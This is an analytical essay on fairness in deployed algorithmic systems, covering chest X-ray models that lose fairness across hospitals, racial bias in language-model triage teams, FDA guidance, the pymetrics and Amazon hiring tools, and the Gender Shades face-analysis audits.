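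This is a good case for repairing a system rather than abandoning it. The researchers knew the cause, the data for a better target already existed, and the developer could use it without rebuilding the system. It is less clear what patients would have gained from going back to the existing process. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each score band. Doctors who saw the scores corrected very little of the disparity, and the study did not measure how they would have chosen patients without the scores.

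But hospitals were already using the model, so a delay would have meant withdrawing it until the new version was ready. The paper mentions no such pause. In another simulation, the hospital kept the old scores but enrolled the patients with the worst predicted health within each score band, which raised the Black share of enrolment to 26.9%. A hospital that did not want to suspend the programme could have done something similar while it waited.

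### De-biased in Boston, tested elsewhere

Amsterdam's repair failed when the city moved from past cases to new applicants. Medical models carry a similar risk whenever a hospital buys one developed elsewhere.

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston. Each was trained to detect an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, or the absence of any abnormality. Some models had ordinary training, while others used de-biasing methods, such as giving more weight to small groups or penalising a model whose internal data revealed a patient's group. The researchers then tested the models on five other X-ray collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

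The main measure was underdiagnosis, meaning how often a model missed disease in people who had it. With ordinary training, this rate differed between age groups by as much as 30 percentage points.

The researchers suspected that the models were using demographic shortcuts. If older patients in the training data have enlarged hearts more often, a model can improve its predictions by picking up signs of age instead of signs of heart disease. They tested this by freezing each trained model and training a simple classifier to predict the patient's age, sex or race from the model's internal representation of the X-ray. The more accurate the classifier was, the larger the model's underdiagnosis gap tended to be, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.82 in the combinations the paper highlights. This supports the shortcut explanation but does not prove it, because a model can contain demographic information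 without using it.

De-biasing worked well on other patients from the same source. For enlarged hearts, the best methods closed a 20-percentage-point gap between the oldest and youngest adults with little loss of overall accuracy. For X-rays with no abnormality, the fairer models were less evenly calibrated across groups, the kind of trade-off the theorems predict.

The more accurate models in Boston were also usually the more accurate ones on the other collections, but fairness often did not carry over. Yang and colleagues examined 16 combinations of diagnosis and demographic characteristic. In five of them, models with smaller fairness gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in another three the relationship was positive but weak. So in half of the combinations, a good result in Boston was a poor or even misleading guide to fairness at other hospitals.

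For example, one model learned from Californian data to recognise X-rays without abnormalities, and on that data it missed disease about equally often in women and men. On the Boston data, it missed disease more often in women, by 3.2 percentage points, a gap the Californian audit could not have revealed. The error rate rose for both sexes, by 3.9 points for women but only 0.8 for men.

A developer usually has no data from the hospitals that will later buy the model, so Yang and colleagues looked for a way to choose a model using only the original data. Among models with acceptable accuracy, those with the least demographic information in their internal representations had smaller gaps between groups at other hospitals, on average, than those with the smallest gaps on the original data.

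### What the follow-up studies changed

Later research partly supports this advice but gives reason not to take it too far. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) erased the age, sex and race information that a simple classifier could extract from existing chest X-ray models, and the age gaps in underdiagnosis narrowed. They fitted the erasure on all patients, including the test patients, so the experiment tested causes but did not provide a repair that a hospital could use.

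Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, tried to remove demographic information more completely, using data in which a disease was more common in one group than in another. For enlarged hearts, the gap in error rates between the sexes fell from 9 percentage points to 5, but the gap in positive predictive value rose from 9 to 17. On four of five datasets of ordinary records, such as census and credit data, the same step widened the gap in error rates as well. When a disease is more common in one group, some information about group membership is also information about the disease. They recommend removing only the demographic information that accurate prediction does not need.

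Parikh and colleagues also help to explain why fairness fails to carry over between hospitals. A developer can match a model's internal representations of two groups across all patients, or separately among ill patients and among healthy ones. They prove that only the separate match still holds when the disease's prevalence within each group changes, as it can between hospitals. The proof assumes that ill patients from a given group produce the same kinds of images at both hospitals, and likewise for healthy patients. Different X-ray machines or a different mix of severe and mild cases could break that assumption.

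For race gaps, the score cut-off may matter more than the model's internal representation. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold*, tested 117 chest X-ray models at two American hospitals. Within each hospital, no model was significantly better for one race than another at ranking X-rays with a disease above X-rays without it. But each model used one cut-off for everyone, and at that cut-off the false positive rates differed significantly by race in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median gaps were 12 and 6 false positives per 100 X-rays without the disease. The group with the fewest false positives also tended to have the most missed cases, as happens when one group's scores are lower overall.

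A hospital can adjust a model's cut-off using data from its own patients, without retraining the model. If Lotfinia and colleagues are right, many race gaps in X-ray models need this local adjustment more than a better model. But they did not test such a repair, and their tests could have missed modest differences in ranking. Separate cut-offs for each race would also bring back the objection to treating patients with the same score differently.

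When the study's researchers pooled patients from all the hospitals, 40 of the 117 models showed a significant race difference in ranking, but the difference disappeared within each hospital. Auditors who combine data from several hospitals can therefore mistake a difference between hospitals for a difference between races.

Other results on repair are mixed. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) reports that retraining only the last stage of an X-ray model reduced disparities by sex, age and race on both the original Californian data and the Boston data. This is a counter-example to Yang and colleagues, though it covers only one transfer between two American hospitals. In *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, de-biasing a pneumonia model reduced the excess of false alarms among women but widened the gap between the sexes in how many true cases it found.

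Retraining at the new site does not always remove disparities either. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* describes a model for predicting prolonged opioid use that researchers moved to the US veterans' health system. Retraining made it more accurate, but disparities remained for Hispanic patients, among others.

A hospital buying a model should therefore treat the developer's audit as a reason to run its own test. It can run the model in the background and delay use until it has enough diagnosed cases from each group. It should also test its doctors in the same way. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared one advanced X-ray model with radiologists and found consistently larger disparities in the model. Withholding that model would leave patients with diagnosis by radiologists, which is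 the fairer process.

### Emergency triage by teams of language models

The care-management model had a racial disparity although it never saw patients' race. In an emergency triage experiment reported in *Disparity Laundering* (2026), the word for the patient's race itself caused the disparity. Wang, Wang and Yang took 120 real emergency cases and wrote several versions of each, differing only in the one word giving the patient's race.

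Five copies of the same language model worked as a team. Each copy first rated the patient's urgency alone, on a five-level scale that emergency departments use. The copies then discussed the case for two rounds, and a final step combined their answers into one decision. The experiment covered five language models and four arrangements of who could read whose answers, with three runs of each combination, for a total of 60.

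In 57 of the 60 runs, the teams rated the Black version as more urgent than the White version on average. In the other three there was no difference. The runs used the same patients and the same five models, so they are not 60 independent tests, but such a consistent direction is unlikely to be chance.

The shift was modest, averaging 0.019 to 0.069 of a level over three runs. By comparison, the teams' ratings differed from the hospital's recorded level by about 0.7 to 1 level on average. Most patients got the same rating either way. When the models answered alone, changing the race changed the rating in 6% to 11% of answers, but those changes were lopsided. With the model Llama, 99 changes favoured the Black version and 11 favoured the White one.

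Some common audits would miss this disparity. Comparing accuracy by race would not reveal it because the average errors were almost equal, and neither would reading the decisions one patient at a time, since each looks reasonable on its own. When two of the models had to explain their decisions, none of the 1,983 explanations behind differing decisions mentioned race. An auditor can see the disparity only by running both versions of the same patient through a model and comparing the answers.

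That comparison also works on a single model, so testing the models separately would have revealed the direction of the bias, but not the size of the team's disparity. For every model, discussion preserved or enlarged the gap in at least one arrangement, and that arrangement differed from model to model. Wang and colleagues also found a disparity that appeared only during discussion. In teams that communicated through a central member, decisions about medical imaging moved in favour of men after the first round. The final decisions showed no difference between the sexes, so this finding may matter little to patients.

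Several obvious repairs failed. Adding an instruction to be fair at the final step barely changed the gap, and removing every mention of race from that step's input had just as little effect. The disparity was already in the numerical ratings before that step. Asking each copy to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations.

Wang and colleagues prefer to give each copy a different version of the patient. When every copy could read all the others' answers, this reduced the gap between the copies that saw the Black and White versions by 67% to 94%. In the same experiment, leaving race out of the case from the start was simpler and worked at least as well. The versions are then identical, so the gap must be zero, and accuracy hardly changed. Removing race would not be enough if other details in the record revealed it. Otherwise, a team with this defect needs to delay release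 only briefly.

Whether the shift is a harm is debatable, since it gave Black patients more urgent care. Wang and colleagues argue that it is, because emergency departments have limited staff and beds, and moving one patient forward makes another wait. Unnecessary tests and admissions also carry risks. Some of their data support the opposite view. The models tended to rate patients as less urgent than the hospital had, so in four of the five models the shift brought ratings for the Black versions slightly closer to the hospital's. But it also produced more ratings that were more urgent than the hospital's. In one model there were 7 of these for the Black version and none for the White version, and in another there were 14 and 2.

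The recorded levels may be too low for Black patients if hospital staff underrated how urgent their conditions were. But the models were responding to a word, not to signs of neglected illness, so there is no reason to expect the higher ratings to go to the patients whom staff had overlooked. If a hospital acted on these ratings, the shift would harm the people who waited longer because of it. They would probably be few, but leaving out one word takes almost no effort, so a hospital has little reason to accept even a small disparity.

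### What the FDA asks for

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on what makers of AI-enabled medical devices should submit before marketing them. The guidance covers both full applications for approval and the shorter premarket notifications, according to the law firm King & Spalding in *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). It recommends that makers report performance separately for subgroups, such as patients of different sexes, ages, races and ethnicities, but does not limit how much performance may differ between them.

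Subgroup results from the developer's own hospital would not have revealed the failures that Yang and colleagues found. They noted in 2024 that the FDA did not require developers to test clinical AI on outside data.

There is no well-known case in which a poor subgroup result blocked a device. This is weak evidence about how strict the FDA is, because the agency publishes summaries of the devices it clears but generally not the submissions it turns down. A maker may also drop or change a product before the FDA formally refuses it.

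Published research suggests that few developers set their own limit on disparities between groups. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of AI that interprets pregnancy ultrasounds. Only 11 compared results between groups of mothers, and five of those found significant accuracy gaps of more than five percentage points. None of the 78 had set a disparity limit in advance.

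The FDA has also made it easier to repair a device after release. Its final guidance of August 2025, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, covers plans in which a maker describes future changes in advance, so that it doesn't need a new submission for each one. A maker could use such a plan to adjust score cut-offs or retrain a model for new hospitals, with a subgroup test after every change. Without that test, an update could bring back a disparity that the original audit had ruled out. Updates to language models carry the same risk.

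## Hiring tools: one abandoned, one released after passing its tests

Large employers use software to narrow thousands of applications down to as many as recruiters can read. Amazon abandoned a tool for ranking résumés after its developers found that it marked women down. The American company pymetrics required each of its models to pass a numerical test for disparities before an employer could use it, but later research still found disparities among the real applicants.

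### Amazon's résumé tool

Almost everything the public knows about Amazon's tool comes from one Reuters story, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which relied on anonymous sources familiar with the project. They said that Amazon began the work in 2014 with a team in Edinburgh that grew to about a dozen people. The team built 500 models, each for a particular type of job and location, and trained them to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The tool rated candidates from one to five stars.

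Amazon trained the tool on résumés it had received over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the tool did not treat men and women alike when rating candidates for technical jobs. It penalised résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and marked down graduates of two all-women's colleges. It also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

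Dastin does not report what the models learned to predict, so the cause of the penalty for "women's" is uncertain. If the models learned to distinguish applicants Amazon had hired from those it had rejected, a shortage of women among the applicants would not explain the penalty unless Amazon had also hired women at a lower rate than men. But the team wanted to search the web for promising candidates. If the models learned to find people who resembled past applicants, the shortage alone could explain the penalty.

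Amazon edited the models so that these particular terms no longer affected the rating. Dastin's sources said the models could still discriminate in other ways. Any of the 50,000 terms could act as a proxy for sex, and the developers could correct only the ones they had noticed. Verbs such as "executed" are hard to notice as proxies because few people reading a résumé would think of them as information about sex. A better check would have been to compare the ratings of similarly qualified men and women after each edit, but there is no public record that Amazon did so.

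Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017 because executives had lost hope in the project. Bias was only one of the reasons, as the tool also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs and its results were almost random. Many later accounts left out these other failures. *Amazon Reportedly Killed an AI Recruitment System* (Meyer, 2018), a Fortune article based on the Reuters story and published the same day, had a headline that gave discrimination as the only reason. The system does not seem to have been useful, so the case is a weak precedent for withholding a useful system because of a disparity.

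Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters had never used the tool "to evaluate candidates". Dastin's sources said that recruiters had looked at its recommendations but had never relied on them alone, and Amazon did not dispute that they had looked. Nobody has published the tool's selection rates, its test results, the number of people affected or figures for the recruiters' own choices, so nobody outside Amazon can tell whether women did better under the existing process.

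### The four-fifths rule

Nothing in the Reuters story suggests that Amazon had set a disparity limit for its tool. The limit pymetrics used came from American employment law. On 25 August 1978, four federal agencies adopted common guidelines on how employers choose staff, published as *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). One was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against job discrimination.

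To apply the four-fifths rule, an employer calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group. If 60% of White applicants and 45% of Black applicants get an interview, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 45/60, or 0.75. Under the rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013), federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This does not make the hiring procedure illegal, because the employer can still defend it by showing that it is related to the job and that the business needs it.

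The rule is easy to apply because it doesn't require knowing who would have done the job well. But its strictness depends on how many people pass. An employer that passes 95% of one group and 77% of another has a ratio of 0.81 and meets the rule, even though it rejects the second group more than four times as often. An employer that passes 5% of one group and 3.5% of another has a ratio of 0.70 and fails, although the gap is only 1.5 percentage points. The same model can therefore pass at one score cut-off and fail at another.

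The EEOC now plans to rescind its version of the guidelines. The National Law Review reports that the agency projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the proposal has gone to the White House for review. Other agencies' versions would remain, and the one for federal contractors was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in June 2026.

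### How pymetrics tested its models

Applicants screened by pymetrics play short online games, which the company uses to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and altruism. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe how the company built a model for each client:

1. Between 50 and 100 of the client's high-performing employees in the job play the games.
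2. The company picks a comparison group from its database of past players to stand in for likely applicants.
3. A model learns to tell the two groups apart. The software tries different combinations of the measurements from the games, looking for one that predicts well and has a small disparity.
4. The company runs the model on a separate test group, typically more than 10,000 past players who have given their sex and race. It calculates impact ratios for men and women and for five racial and ethnic categories.
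5. A data scientist releases the best-performing model whose lowest impact ratio is at least 0.8.

The final test used two score cut-offs, the 50th and 70th percentiles, which were the usual boundaries between "not recommended", "recommended" and "highly recommended", although clients could choose others. If no model was both accurate enough and within the disparity limit, the company did not release one. It could then go back to the client and choose a different set of employees for the model to learn from. Amsterdam had no numerical disparity limit when it stopped its welfare model.

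The de-biasing happens in the third step, where the software can leave out measurements that contribute to a disparity. The model never receives an applicant's sex or race, but how people play can act as a proxy. In data from one client, Wilson and colleagues found that men and women differed significantly on 19 of the 64 measurements.

The company also said that it retested models after release, using actual applicants, and replaced any that failed. This second test matters because the first one uses past players, who may differ from the applicants for a particular job.

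### The 2021 audit

Wilson and three other computer scientists at Northeastern University audited the process in the summer of 2020 and published their findings in 2021. They had the source code, internal manuals and records of seven completed client projects, including the full data for one. They checked whether the code applied the four-fifths rule correctly, whether models used sex or race as inputs, and whether a mistake or deliberate manipulation could get a biased model past the test.

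The code calculated the ratios correctly, and the models did not use demographic data as inputs. The auditors then tried to defeat the test with manipulated data about a client's employees. Sometimes the software still found a model that met the rule; otherwise, no model passed and the process stopped.

The auditors did find a gap in the company's controls, because the software let data scientists upload a model without running the test. The company relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.

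When a player skipped part of a game, the company filled the gap with the median for all players, and some racial groups had more gaps than others. They also tested other ways of filling the gaps, which made little difference to the result. The model they examined met the four-fifths rule at cut-offs up to the 80th percentile, so a client that wanted only the top tenth of applicants could not have relied on that finding.

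Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed, within the narrow limits of what they had examined. They had agreed in advance not to question the four-fifths rule or test combined groups such as Black women. They did not examine whether the games predict performance at work, and did not audit models customised for particular clients or the tests after release.

The auditors also could not check directly whether the test group resembled real applicants. Pymetrics told them that over 75% of players completed its demographic survey, but in a larger set of records that researchers later obtained, only 40% of applicants had given their race. The figures may be compatible, because employers decide whether pymetrics can ask, and the 75% may cover only people who were asked. Even so, the test group came from a more selective part of the database than the 75% suggests.

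The company paid for the audit through a grant to the university, and four company employees are among the paper's eight authors. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that payment raises legitimate concerns about objectivity. To limit these concerns, the auditors took the money before delivering any findings, kept the final say over the text and published the contract and budget on a web page, *Algorithm Audits*. The paper also states that the company's employees did not alter the methods or results. The company had 30 days to fix any problem before the auditors could make it public.

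Payment could still influence what an audit covers, even if it does not change the findings. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* examines early audits of hiring systems and the incentives behind them, and argues that fairer hiring is not guaranteed without meaningful standards. The agreed scope of the pymetrics audit is a greater weakness than the payment. The auditors answered their questions carefully, but an employer would also need to know what happened to the people who applied.

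### How a pooled result can hide a failing job

An invented example shows why it matters which applicants an auditor counts together. A company uses a screening tool for two jobs, and 1,000 people from each of two groups apply.

| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio for B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer service: recommended / applied | 360 / 600 (60%) | 480 / 800 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Financial analyst: recommended / applied | 240 / 400 (60%) | 80 / 200 (40%) | 0.67 |
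| Both jobs together | 600 / 1,000 (60%) | 560 / 1,000 (56%) | 0.93 |

The pooled ratio of 0.93 is well above 0.8, but the tool fails by a wide margin for the analyst job. At group A's rate, it would have recommended 120 of the 200 group B applicants for that job instead of 80. This gap doesn't show in the pooled ratio because most of group B applied for the other job.

Pooling can also create a disparity that neither job has. Suppose the tool recommends 80% of both groups for customer service and 30% of both groups for the analyst job. If 800 people from group A apply for customer service and 200 for the analyst job, while group B does the reverse, the overall rates are 70% for group A and 40% for group B. The pooled ratio is 0.57, although the ratio for each job is exactly 1. Testing each job separately therefore measures more accurately, not just more strictly, how the tool treats people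 who want the same job.

### What happened to real applicants

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues at Stanford and other universities used the company's records of what happened after release in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026). They analysed about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The company supplied the data under an agreement that let it remove confidential information from the paper but not block the findings. The researchers treated a score of at least 0.5 as a recommendation and anything lower as a rejection, because employers with thousands of applicants are unlikely to look at the lower-scoring ones.

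They calculated impact ratios for each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact if its ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. They left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had given their race. The pooled impact ratios in the table are calculated from the selection rates above them.

| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
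| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled selection rate | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Pooled impact ratio | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Positions tested | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 47 (5.3%) | 82 (10.6%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 14.7% | 25.9% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Shortfall in recommendations | 29,320 | 11,513 | 647 | 1,519 |

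Every group passes when the data are pooled, yet about a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to positions with adverse impact against them. Grouping positions by occupation also hid most of the problem. The average ratio fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, where it was 0.79 for Asian applicants across just ten positions and 0.65 for Black applicants across just eight.

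A group's shortfall is the number of additional applications from that group that the models would have recommended if they had selected it at the same rate as the most-selected group in the positions with adverse impact. The shortfall is larger for Asian applicants than for Black applicants because Asian applicants submitted about five times as many applications. It was 3.8% of all applications from Asian applicants and 7.4% of all applications from Black applicants. The shortfall measures lost recommendations, not lost jobs, since employers went on to interview and reject many of the people the models recommended.

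Disparities between the sexes were rare, with adverse impact against women in only 17 positions and against men in one. The combined groups that the 2021 auditors had agreed not to test did worse. Among applications from Black women, 44% went to positions with adverse impact against them. Part of that increase comes from the method, because comparing each group with the most-selected of many small groups makes a low ratio more likely.

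About 60% of applicants in the study had not given their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect this to make their totals too low. That is probably right for the number of people affected, but the ratios could be too high or too low if applicants who gave their race differ from those who did not. The applicants came from around the world, and London was the most common city, so many of these positions may fall outside American law. The researchers could not tell whether the models picked good employees, or whether a less discriminatory model would have worked as well.

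The paper includes no reply from pymetrics, which another company had bought in August 2022. Its agreement with the researchers allowed pymetrics to begin repairs when it saw negative findings and have them described in the paper, but the paper describes none. The closest thing to a defence is earlier work by Kassir and colleagues at pymetrics, who reported in 2023 that selection rates did not differ enough to prompt scrutiny under American law. They had pooled all applications, and Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they did so. The two groups disagree about whether pooling is the right way to apply the rule. The guidelines consider discrimination job by job, so Bommasani and colleagues have the stronger case.

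### Repeated rejection

Many employers used pymetrics, so a person who scored badly on one of its models might score badly on others. Applicants could take the games only once every 330 days, and pymetrics reused their results for any other applications they made in that time. In 42 cases, different employers shared the same model.

Among people who applied to four positions, the models rejected 10% from all four. If rejections were independent, each with the average probability of 41.8%, the figure would be about 3%. Among the 522 people who applied to ten positions, the models rejected 4% from all ten. That is only about 21 people, and some of their applications may have gone to the same employer.

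Some agreement between models is expected, since a person unsuitable for one job may be unsuitable for similar ones. To see whether employers also agree without a shared vendor, Bommasani and colleagues looked at an earlier experiment by Kline and colleagues, who had sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms. Repeated rejections in that experiment were about as common as chance would predict. But Kline and colleagues had designed the applicants to be equally appealing, so there were no consistently weak candidates for the firms to agree on. The comparison is therefore poor evidence that separate employers would disagree about real people.

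The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models, and even the least successful person received 52 recommendations. When the simulated applicants applied only to positions that attracted similar people, they needed 25 applications to reduce the chance of being rejected everywhere to below 0.1%. Ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that a shared algorithm need not shut anyone out of work. If every firm ranks candidates in the same order and hires the best one still available, people lower down the list get offers once those above them have taken jobs. This argument works well for hiring from a ranked list but less well for a screening tool with a fixed cut-off, because a rejected applicant's score stays below the cut-off no matter how many other people find work.

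An impact ratio would not reveal repeated rejection. If every model rejected the same 40% of people in each group, all the ratios would be 1, even though those people were rejected every time.

### What a pass before release can certify

A pass shows that one model, at the cut-offs tested, selected the groups in one test set at similar enough rates. The result may not hold for a specific job, because its applicants may differ from the test group. Black applicants to an investment bank, for example, may play the games differently from the average Black player in the database, and applicants from other groups may also differ from their group's average.

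This could explain why many models failed with real applicants after the 2021 auditors had found the testing process sound. Customising models for clients could also have contributed. Neither paper establishes the cause, and Bommasani and colleagues do not report whether the company's own later tests caught any of the failures.

Testing a model for one job requires data from that job's applicants. An employer can collect it by running the model in the background for the first few hundred applicants. If the ratio is too low, the employer can withhold the model for that job and keep using it for others. The same check would also produce the recruiters' selection rates, which are missing from the public record on Amazon.

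A result for a whole employer can reveal a general pattern, but like a vendor's total, it can hide a job where the tool fails. A total across many employers is weaker still, although New York City's audit law allows vendors to pool data this way. Testing each job separately is not always possible, and fewer than half of the 1,746 positions had enough data to test for adverse impact against Black applicants. An employer could combine small, similar jobs that use the same model and cut-off, as long as it compares applicants within each job before adding up the results. This avoids the false disparity in the second invented example, but it could still miss a problem in one small job.

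## Commercial face and image recognition: outside audits, retraining and withdrawal

Researchers needed pymetrics's code and permission to audit the company. Auditors of commercial face software needed neither, because companies sold it as an online service and any customer could send in photographs and count the mistakes. After a 2018 audit, the companies it named retrained their software, which then made far fewer errors. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft also withdrew or restricted products between 2020 and 2022, but the reasons they gave had little to do with the audit results.

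The audits tested face analysis, which estimates characteristics such as a person's sex or age from a photograph. Face recognition instead checks whether two photographs show the same person, or searches a collection for a match. Amazon and its critics later argued about whether poor results in one are evidence about the other.

### Gender Shades

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested how well three companies' software told women from men. About 80% and 86% of the people in the two existing photograph collections they examined had lighter skin, so they built their own collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had many women, and their countries' populations lie towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist placed each person on a six-point scale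 of skin types, which the researchers split into lighter (53.6% of the people) and darker (46.4%). They preferred skin type to race because racial categories differ between countries and cover a wide range of skin colours.

They chose Microsoft, where Gebru worked at the time, and IBM for their large market shares. They added Face++, a service from the Chinese company Megvii, because earlier research had found that face recognition systems tend to work better on people from the region where the systems were developed. The table shows how often each service gave the wrong sex in April and May 2017.

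| | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

All three did worst on darker-skinned women, which the overall figures don't show. An error rate of 35% is very poor on a question with two possible answers, since a coin toss would be wrong only half the time.

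The paper describes these error rates as one minus the positive predictive value, but that seems to be a labelling mistake. Face++ correctly labelled 78.7% of the 566 women, or about 445, and wrongly labelled about 5 of the 704 men as women. So about 99% of its "female" labels were correct, a figure the paper lists as the true positive rate. The error rates in the table must therefore be the share of each group whose sex the software got wrong. The finding stands, but an auditor who checked only how often "female" labels were correct would have missed it.

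The African portraits tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses than the European ones, which could have caused some of the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the 437 South African portraits, which were of good quality and included both lighter- and darker-skinned people. On these portraits, the error rates for darker-skinned women were still 24% to 36%, and every mistake Microsoft's software made was on a darker-skinned woman. Photograph quality is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, though the South African set had only about 27 lighter-skinned women. Skin colour itself may not be the cause either. The researchers suggest that the training data may have lacked certain facial features or ways of presenting as a woman.

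### The re-audit

The auditors sent their results to the three companies in December 2017 and named the companies publicly in February 2018. All three released new versions within about six months. In August 2018, for *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) ran the same portraits through the new versions and added two companies, Amazon and the smaller firm Kairos. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

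| | May 2017 | August 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |

Darker-skinned women still had the highest error rate on every service after the repair, but overall error fell by 6 to 8 percentage points and results did not visibly worsen for any other group. This is consistent with the theorems about conflicting measures, because the conflict shrinks as prediction becomes nearly perfect. The first versions were so far from perfect that the companies could improve them for one group without making them worse for another.

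IBM and Microsoft both mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their new versions, which is good evidence that the audit prompted the work. They credited better training data but did not publish enough detail for outsiders to separate its effect from that of other changes. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence. Their 2018 results were similar to the named companies' 2017 results, as one would expect if public naming had made the difference. But nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too.

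IBM rebuilt the photograph set itself and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, compared with 17.0% in the re-audit. The rates differed largely because IBM counted only answers with confidence scores above 99%, while the auditors counted every answer. In the first audit, the software's confidence scores had been lowest for darker-skinned women, so IBM's rule left out many of the hardest cases. The re-audit also left out photographs in which the software found no face. If the software missed darker-skinned faces more often, the true disparity was larger.

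Collecting better data can also harm people. Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) warn that audits of face software may hurt the groups they are meant to protect, partly because the photographs are sensitive personal data. After Gender Shades, IBM built a more varied training set from photographs on the sharing site Flickr, without asking the people in them.

### Amazon's objections

Matt Wood, who ran AI at Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, rejected the re-audit in a blog post, *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. Rekognition, Amazon's image software, does both face analysis and face recognition. Wood objected that the researchers had tested face analysis and drawn conclusions about face recognition, which uses different technology and training data. ITIF, an American technology policy think tank, made the same complaint about the news coverage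 in its *Note to Press* (2019).

Nobody can convert an error rate for guessing sex into one for matching faces, but a group of researchers including Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio argued that bias in one system is a reason to worry about the other, according to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019). Later in 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms. Many wrongly matched pairs of photographs of Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as pairs of White faces. That result supports the worry about the industry, though it does not give an error rate for Amazon's Rekognition.

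Wood also complained that the study did not state its score cut-off, and wrote that police should act only on matches with at least 99% confidence. Buolamwini answered that people often leave such software on its default settings, and that it can give wrong results with high confidence. Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed* reports that an Oregon sheriff's office that used Rekognition said it set no confidence cut-off, though its officers treated matches only as leads.

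Amazon's strongest point was that it had updated the software in November 2018, after the re-audit. Amazon tested the new version on 12,000 photographs, split evenly between men and women and among six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in accuracy. Buolamwini replied that some customers keep using older versions and that Amazon had published too little about its photographs for anyone to check the result. An average for a whole ethnic group could also hide errors on its darkest-skinned members. In a separate test of face recognition, Amazon found no false matches at the 99% cut-off. But a high cut-off makes software miss more true matches, and Wood did not report how many it missed.

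### The product decisions of 2020 and 2022

On 8 June 2020 IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress that the company no longer offered general-purpose face recognition or analysis software. According to Meyer's *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance* (2020), Krishna wrote that IBM opposed the use of such technology for mass surveillance, racial profiling and human rights violations. He also wrote that AI for law enforcement needs testing for bias, as the Law Society of Ireland's *IBM pledge to shelve facial-rec tech over bias concerns* (2020) reports. IBM's main stated objection, to what customers might do with the software, was broader than the re-audit's finding that the software still gave the wrong sex for 17% of darker-skinned women. IBM continued to support existing clients, according to ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues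 Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*. Because it had withdrawn only general-purpose software, it could also still build face recognition for a particular customer.

Two days later Amazon paused police use of its face recognition for a year. Its short statement, *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*, gave only one reason, to allow Congress time to pass rules, and did not mention bias or the audits. In May 2021 Amazon extended the pause without saying why or for how long, according to the Associated Press article *Amazon to continue pause on police use of facial recognition*.

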